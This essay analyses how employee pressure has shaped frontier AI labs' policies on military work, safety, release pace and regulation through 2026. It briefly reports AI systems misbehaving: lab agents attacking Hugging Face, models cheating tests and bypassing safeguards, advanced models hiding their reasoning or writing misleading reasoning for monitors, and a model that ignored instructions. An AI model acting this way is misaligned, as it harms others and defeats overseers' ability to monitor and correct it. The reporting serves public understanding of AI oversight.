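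Respondents disagreed about what would change their minds. Among those who already felt positive about defence work, 40% said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. Limiting projects to administrative or non-combat uses appealed to 45% of the negative group. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI a few weeks before the survey, but two thirds of respondents had never heard of them. After reading about them, more than half said the principles made no difference.

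The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, surveyed 1,178 software engineers in 2020 and early 2021. At least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, but nearly 90% of all respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies, according to ExecutiveGov.

Only 4% of the people CSET invited took the survey, and those with strong feelings about the military may have been more or less likely to reply. Most respondents were engineers and applied researchers rather than the scientists frontier labs compete for. Still, the results suggest a lab could take on a lot of defence work without losing many recruits if it avoided weapons.

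### The argument for working with the military

Supporters of military work argue that democracies have to defend themselves against governments such as China's and Russia's, which will use AI whether or not American engineers approve. They say that if the companies with the best models refuse to help, their own country's soldiers will fight with worse equipment, and more of them may die. Jeff Bezos of Amazon warned that the United States would be in trouble if large technology companies refused to work with the Defense Department. Alexander Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, wrote that a society which sends people into danger owes them the tools to do their job.

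They also object that researchers have no right to decide the matter. Voters elect the government, legislators pass the laws that limit it, and courts enforce those laws. "Any lawful use" leaves the limits to Congress and the courts. A few hundred well-paid employees are accountable to nobody, and some are not citizens of the country whose defence they want to restrict. If they can veto a policy because they are hard to replace, they have a power that nobody voted to give them.

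There is also a practical worry that an army can't depend on a supplier that might withdraw its product or change its behaviour during a war. The appeals court accepted a version of this argument. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court noted that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory alter it through updates, and that Claude had refused some government tasks, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, telling CNBC that much of the department's supply chain consists of weapons developers, who are no use to it if they can't use the software for weapons.

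I think the argument about defending democracies is strong against refusing all military work, but much weaker against Anthropic's exceptions. A weapon that attacks the wrong people because its model is unreliable does not help the soldiers who use it. Mass surveillance of Americans does little to deter China. The law may not prevent such surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can already buy personal data from brokers and use AI to assemble it into a picture of someone's life.

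The objection that researchers are unelected is also weaker than it seems, because an engineer who declines to build a weapon doesn't stop the government from buying one elsewhere, and the Pentagon did find other suppliers. The objection would be stronger if every capable lab refused. But democracies have long relied on people being able to refuse, such as soldiers who will not fire on a crowd, and an autonomous weapon would remove that safeguard. *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026), an article carried by the Indian news agency PTI, makes this point about Anthropic's demand to keep a human in the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike.

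The concern about supply is reasonable and justifies choosing another supplier, as any customer may, but it does not obviously justify a label that discourages other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

### Why Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

| Dispute | Demand | Leverage | Words | Deeds | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Cancel Maven and renounce warfare technology | 4,000 signatures, a dozen resignations, bad publicity | Regret, then the AI Principles | Left Maven in 2019 | Pledge dropped after six years and eight months |
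| Microsoft, 2018 | Withdraw the JEDI bid | Staff protest | Defended the bid | Won the contract | No concession |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No known demand before the refusal | Staff who support the company's limits | Refused two uses | Lost its Pentagon business | Nine months so far |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Change or drop the Pentagon deal | Dissent, a senior resignation, a boycott | Apology | Promised to renegotiate parts | Unclear |
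| Google, 2026 | Refuse classified work | 1,000 signatures, resignations, a union campaign | "Proudly" works with the military | Signed the contract | No concession on the contract |

Recruitment probably contributed to Google's decision in 2018. Its AI laboratories employed many former academics, its most senior researchers had misgivings, and DeepMind's leaders opposed military work outright. But the warning about talent came from employees who wanted to persuade their managers, and the backlash Greene spoke of included bad publicity as well as internal protest.

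Google could also give up Maven without much loss, because it still earned the vast majority of its revenue from advertising. Microsoft needed AI researchers too, but it kept its bid for a contract worth far more. This difference fits the theory that a lab will make a commitment to please its staff only while losing them would hurt it more than the commitment does.

Timing helps to separate the possible causes of Google's reversal. Government demand cannot fully explain why Google removed the pledge in February 2025, because Hegseth's directive and the punishment of Anthropic came a year later. Those events do help to explain the April 2026 contract, since by then Google had seen what happened to a company that refused. Rivals' conduct fits the 2025 removal better. Anthropic had been on classified networks since mid-2024, so Google's restraint no longer kept frontier AI away from the military,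 if it ever had.

Layoffs are a common explanation for employees' weakness. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting had reduced workers' leverage. She also said that Google had made it harder to organise by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. But layoffs explain less about DeepMind's researchers, because rival companies were offering them very large sums to leave. If scarce skills alone gave staff power over policy, those researchers should have had more power in 2026 than Google's staff had in 2018.

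DeepMind's staff also had to argue against leaders who had once supported them. Hassabis, previously their best ally, had sold his company on condition that nobody use its technology for war, but he now defended the change. He may sincerely have changed his mind, as many people did after Russia invaded Ukraine.

They also had few other labs to move to. Researchers who reject all military work would find no American frontier lab that shares their view, because even Anthropic's models were used in the war with Iran. Those who object only to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance could move to Anthropic, so Google has more reason to worry about losing them than the first group.

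## Staff pressure over safety, the pace of AI and regulation

In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman, and the board agreed to reinstate him within five days of firing him. No later staff campaign at a frontier lab has won as much. Employees have since demanded slower development, support for regulation and the right to criticise their employers, and companies have more often responded by changing their statements than by changing their conduct.

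### The revolt that brought back Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive and had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of investors' profits. On 17 November four directors, including Ilya Sutskever, fired Altman, saying without giving details that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman resigned in protest, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire both men. Employees wrote in a letter that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone else at OpenAI too, and demanded that the directors reinstate Altman and then resign. Sutskever signed the letter three days after the firing.

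The directors could not run a laboratory with 70 people. The staff were hard to replace, they acted together, and another employer with plenty of chips was ready to hire them. They also stood to lose money if Altman left, because investors were about to buy employees' shares and the sale might have collapsed without him. The price valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Some were also loyal to Altman, or angry that the board had explained so little.

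Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, and Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, so the directors might have given in to a much smaller staff revolt. But Microsoft's job offers put pressure on the board only because staff were willing to accept them.

The revolt was not simply a vote against safety. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Safety-minded researchers may still have been less willing to sign. Of the nine researchers who had worked on an OpenAI interpretability paper and were still at the company, only five had signed by the time about 90% of all staff had. If they had been as likely to sign as other staff, a result this low would occur less than 1% of the time, though it is weaker evidence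 if someone checked several groups before finding this one.

Whatever the staff intended, three directors who focused on the safety of general AI lost their seats, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned the following year (Fortune, 2024). The nonprofit board was supposed to protect OpenAI's mission from commercial pressure, but employees who were hard to replace had shown that it could not use its main power against their wishes. Recruitment pressure can therefore weaken a safety commitment as well as strengthen one.

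### The gag agreements and "A Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, a claim Todor Markov later disputed in court. OpenAI removed the terms from its exit papers and told former staff that it would not enforce them. This was a change in conduct, because people who had kept quiet could now speak. Bad publicity and doubts about the terms' legality could explain the change without any pressure from recruitment. But OpenAI also had reason to worry about recruits, because it paid them largely in shares, and a candidate who thinks the company may take his shares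 back will want more of them or go elsewhere.

On 4 June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. They asked companies to accept four principles, which VentureBeat sets out:

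- Do not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish people for such criticism.
- Create an anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent organisations.
- Let staff discuss risks in public if they protect trade secrets.
- Do not punish staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had just accepted most of the first principle. The fourth is much more demanding, because someone has to decide whether the other channels have failed, and the employee and the company will often disagree about that.

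OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and welcomed debate. The signatories had called the company reckless but given few details, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained, so OpenAI could easily answer in general terms. The signatories could reply that confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more. That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of general AI, and that this had a "chilling effect" on those who tried.

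SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, gives employees firmer protection when they report catastrophic risks. It applies even to labs that recruit easily, so it protects employees whether or not they are hard to replace.

### Pacing the frontier

Slowing AI development would be a much bigger sacrifice for a lab than changing its exit papers. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition for a slowdown called "Pacing the Frontier", Curi reports. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He did not want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI, and he said the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

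Coxon's resignation seems to have encouraged the people who stayed, at least for a time. Several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns, and researchers at OpenAI joined in. Mikita Balesni posted that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so.

Days after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that the risks were too great to continue at the current speed, called for the whole industry to slow down, and promised to let outside evaluators check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. OpenAI also committed to bringing in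 outside assessors.

The executives had therefore endorsed the staff's general demand, almost in the petition's own words. Their reasons are less clear. One researcher's resignation may have affected when Amodei published his three-part plan for the industry, but he probably did not write the plan in the few days after the researcher left. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and further incidents followed at several labs, which gave executives a reason to worry whatever their staff thought. A slowdown also usually benefits whoever is ahead, and, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei proposed to slow.

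The labs' conduct changed less. By the day of Anthropic's November share offering, OpenAI had let in evaluators, though Zvi Mowshowitz called them only "somewhat embedded". Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI and Google also had new models, so customers would hardly have noticed a slower pace.

The Standard reports that OpenAI cancelled one release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions. Giving up a flagship model is expensive, but the test results are enough to explain the decision, since a model that ignores instructions is also a poor product. OpenAI launched a cheaper model that week and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

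### OpenAI's state bills and Brockman's $25 million

The clearest claims that scarce researchers have changed a company's politics are about OpenAI. The company had resisted regulation and opposed candidates who supported it. But in 2026 it backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. In September Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to state AI laws. Some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised it.

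Curi's evidence that staff helped to cause these changes comes from several kinds of people:

- Researchers and other employees say they helped push the company towards working with state lawmakers. They know what they said to executives, but they also have reason to exaggerate its effect.
- The unnamed OpenAI investor who said that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep top researchers may well hear how they weigh such things. But this is advice about what they should do, and does not show that fear of losing researchers caused any particular decision.
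- A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. This person disliked the result, so had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers. A White House official, however, called OpenAI an incredible partner.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, makes a similar claim about the whole industry. He argues that companies are scared their staff will see them as "the bad guys", and that hiring and retention will suffer. He is urging people to put more of this kind of pressure on companies, so he too has a reason to think it works.

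OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but credited what the company was seeing in its own technology. The two accounts could both be true, because researchers are usually the first to see what a new model can do, although researchers who persuade executives with test results are not exerting recruitment pressure.

A comparison with Meta suggests that politics mattered too. According to a journalist quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Meta had put $65 million into the midterm elections to oppose AI regulation, then quietly withdrew $25 million. None of the staff campaigns that Curi describes took place at Meta. If Meta cut its political spending by the same amount at about the same time without a public staff revolt, Brockman might also have changed his plans without one.

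Brockman's decision was a change in conduct, but only by one executive, and it saved him $25 million. Supporting a bill is just a statement until the bill passes and the company has to obey it. Neither concession required OpenAI to delay a model. Both are about as large as we would expect if OpenAI were trying to keep valuable employees without giving up much revenue.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

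On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment and had recently posted publicly about the dangers of AI.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, including in work involving an outside evaluator. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the investigation followed a September article about the design of Astra. The design reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its internal designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through self-deleting messages. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats.

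The researchers deny breaking any rules. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to study the Hugging Face attack. He had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the three researchers' open letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

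In their letter, the three asked OpenAI's board and safety committees to let in the promised outside monitors and keep advanced models open to monitoring. They warned that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree. OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping models open to monitoring, and said they were completing contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

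Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers can hardly prove that they leaked nothing. Wiblin thought the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed for each person, yet OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. But OpenAI had good reason to fear leaks, since the authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms weeks earlier. OpenAI may also have enforced a real rule more strictly against people who had become a nuisance.

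OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders. The principles in "A Right to Warn" might not have protected the researcher in either case. They allow employees to disclose confidential information about risks only after other channels have failed, and they still let the company protect its trade secrets.

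The dismissals also show that scarce skills do not protect every researcher equally. If OpenAI loses someone who argues against a faster design because people cannot monitor it, the next model may arrive sooner. The company can lose such people more easily when few colleagues would leave with them. In 2023 about 700 would have left, but there are no reports of anything similar after these dismissals.

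### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft AI law that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Many of the draft's critics belonged to the AI safety community, from which Anthropic recruits.

Under the draft, the government could not block a model unless the danger was both foreseeable and imminent, and great enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a federal court order. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

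Wiblin adds that a court order would expire after 45 days, and that the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it. He doubts that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction the following year would count as imminent.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Anthropic's draft included no licensing or standards for evaluators, and labs could choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model, and that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have prevailed.

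Bullock also defended parts of the bill, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had proposed, and noting that it gave auditors better access to information. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had more reason than most to fear this. Wiblin accepts the point but suggests, as a simple remedy, letting state attorneys general go to the same court. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, objected from the other side that the bill would cover too many companies and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

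Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October. He said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that Anthropic would rewrite it, reconsider the thresholds for harm, and look for ways to stop labs seeking out lenient evaluators. He defended the role of the courts and pointed out that the draft let a court halt a lab's internal use of a model as well as its release. Mowshowitz welcomed that provision but noted that the Hugging Face attack would have fallen far below the thresholds. When Wiblin wrote, Anthropic had still not offered to let states halt a dangerous model themselves.

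Mowshowitz and Wiblin asked Anthropic's employees to question the bill. No public evidence shows that employees caused the promised revision, and two days of criticism from lawmakers, advocates and the press could explain it. The company may have feared for its reputation among recruits, but it would also have needed the critics' help to pass any safety law.

According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*, Anthropic said in June that without a strong federal law, "states should retain full authority to legislate". The company's draft later offered Congress a trade that many safety advocates thought too weak to justify overriding the states. Because the draft was private, it might show what Anthropic really preferred. Cimino says, however, that it left out some of what the company wanted, and that some members of Congress would not pass a law that did nothing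 to restrain regulation.

Amodei answered one critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and clashing with the Pentagon. Calvin's own list included the abandoned promise to pause and Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. Both lists can be accurate, because a company may accept large costs for safety and still avoid a law that would let someone else decide when it has to stop.

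### Models that staff think unsafe to release

By late November, the argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI had shifted to whether to release their next models at all. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models.

The sources described two technical problems. Labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and models get better at cheating as they become more capable, including by bypassing safeguards. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

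Some employees think these problems are solvable, while others would stop training new models. A third group would keep the strongest models inside the company and sell only products built on them, which a company can do without slowing its research. But keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were also unreleased.

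OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The delay is an action rather than a statement of intent, but a company with something worth stealing would want better security anyway. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, which suggests they did not think they were in control.

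Two dozen sources are a small share of the thousands of people who work at the two companies, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than the rest. The warnings reached politicians, and Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time that morning. Share prices move for many reasons, but employees of a listed company now have to consider that a public warning may reduce their own wealth and their colleagues'.

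### Scott Alexander's case for employee organisations

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that worried employees who stay should organise, though he does not think they need an official union. American labour law protects "concerted activity", which can be as little as two employees acting together over their working conditions. A company may not fire people for belonging to such a group, planning demands together or striking over those conditions. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already helps interested employees.

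His argument depends on leading AI researchers being scarce. At most companies, organisers need the law because their employer could replace them all. He thinks that if a dozen leading AI researchers threatened to walk out, the lab would want to negotiate regardless of the law.

Alexander suggests that an organisation could make a lab more careful about firing people, demand to know how much computing power goes to safety, and hold executives to their promises on outside evaluators. Even employees who trust their leaders might want one, because a promise is more believable when people inside the company can check it and make trouble if it is broken.

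The most ambitious use of staff pressure is a deal between staff at rival labs. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a model whose reasoning people cannot monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise do it first. The researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse as well. If both groups threatened to strike, neither company would have to fear that the other would build one first. Executives who made the same agreement might break antitrust law, which is more lenient towards workers.

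The law limits this plan in several ways:

- Protection covers working conditions. Staffing of safety teams, treatment of whistleblowers and the automation of researchers' own jobs probably qualify, but a strike over human extinction alone might not. Employees could still strike, but the company could fire them for it.
- A company may hire permanent replacements during some strikes, even lawful ones.
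- An official union can force a company to bargain, but it needs majority support and has less freedom to campaign on matters outside the workplace.
- The law does not protect supervisors and managers, a limit Alexander does not discuss. It may exclude some of the senior researchers who would be hardest to replace.
- The antitrust exemption is for workers pursuing their own interests. If executives at two labs quietly encouraged their staff to make a deal, a court might treat it as an agreement between the companies. Alexander admits that his example may be on the edge of legality.

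A deal between two labs would also leave Meta or a Chinese company free to build the model. Alexander hopes other companies or governments would adopt the same standard.

He may overestimate what a dozen researchers could demand. He values good ones at tens of millions of dollars each. At $30 million each, twelve are worth $360 million, or between four and five days of Anthropic's revenue at its April 2026 rate. A lab might hire an evaluator to keep the twelve, but it would probably not stop training for six months. Strikers could win a long pause only if enough people joined to delay the next model by about as long as the pause would.

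Alexander urges employees to act soon, because AI systems that improve themselves could start making researchers obsolete as early as 2027. Anthropic says Claude already "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. People still supervise that work, so a strike could interrupt it. Once their supervision is no longer needed, the employees who most fear this automation would lose their influence just as the danger they warned about arrived.

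### Whether unelected researchers should set policy

Karpf asks who should set the pace of AI, and whether the industry should police itself. He was writing about Amodei, but the question applies equally to Amodei's employees, and supporters of military work have raised it against Google's employees. A strike over the pace of AI could impose employees' judgement on people who would rather have a medical discovery a year earlier. Staff also do not always use their power for the public's benefit, as the 2023 share sale suggests. Officials who want a settled national policy have complained to Curi that the companies now switch between supporting and opposing the same proposal.

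The seriousness of the objection depends on what the employees demand. Asking OpenAI to back an auditing bill doesn't take a decision away from an elected government, because legislators still decide whether to pass it. Nor does warning the public about an unreleased model, which gives voters and officials information that only the company had. A private agreement between two groups of researchers on which models anyone may build comes much closer to taking a decision away from government, although a government could still overrule it.

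If employees stay silent, the decision usually falls to executives and investors, who are also unelected and have more money at stake. That is a good reason to let staff speak and refuse work, but not to give them the final say. Anyone who wants the law to limit both groups has to persuade a legislature, and the dispute over Anthropic's draft shows how much the details of such a law can matter.

### Demands and results up to November 2026

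| Episode | Demand | Leverage | Changed statements | Changed conduct | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI board, 2023 | Reinstate Altman | About 700 of 770 staff ready to leave | Not the main issue | Altman back, three directors gone | Microsoft and other investors |
| Gag agreements, 2024 | Freedom to criticise | Publicity, a refusal to sign | Apology | OpenAI dropped the terms | Legal risk |
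| "A Right to Warn", 2024 | Four protections for critics | 13 signatories | General assurances | Little by companies; a California law in 2025 | Legislators' own concerns |
| "Pacing the Frontier" and Coxon, 2026 | Slow down | Over 1,000 signatures, a resignation | Executives agreed | Some outside evaluators; releases continued | Safety incidents, Anthropic's lead |
| OpenAI's politics, 2026 | Accept regulation | Criticism from scarce researchers | Backed two state bills | Brockman kept his $25 million | Political backlash |
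| OpenAI dismissals, 2026 | Monitorable models, outside checks | An open letter | Agreed in principle | Researchers not reinstated | Evaluators already promised |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Stronger powers to stop models | Mostly outside criticism | Promised a revision | No final text | Lawmakers' objections |
| Unreleased models, 2026 | Hold back or stop training | Anonymous warnings | Both labs said they may slow down | New rules at OpenAI, a training delay at Anthropic | Test results, security |
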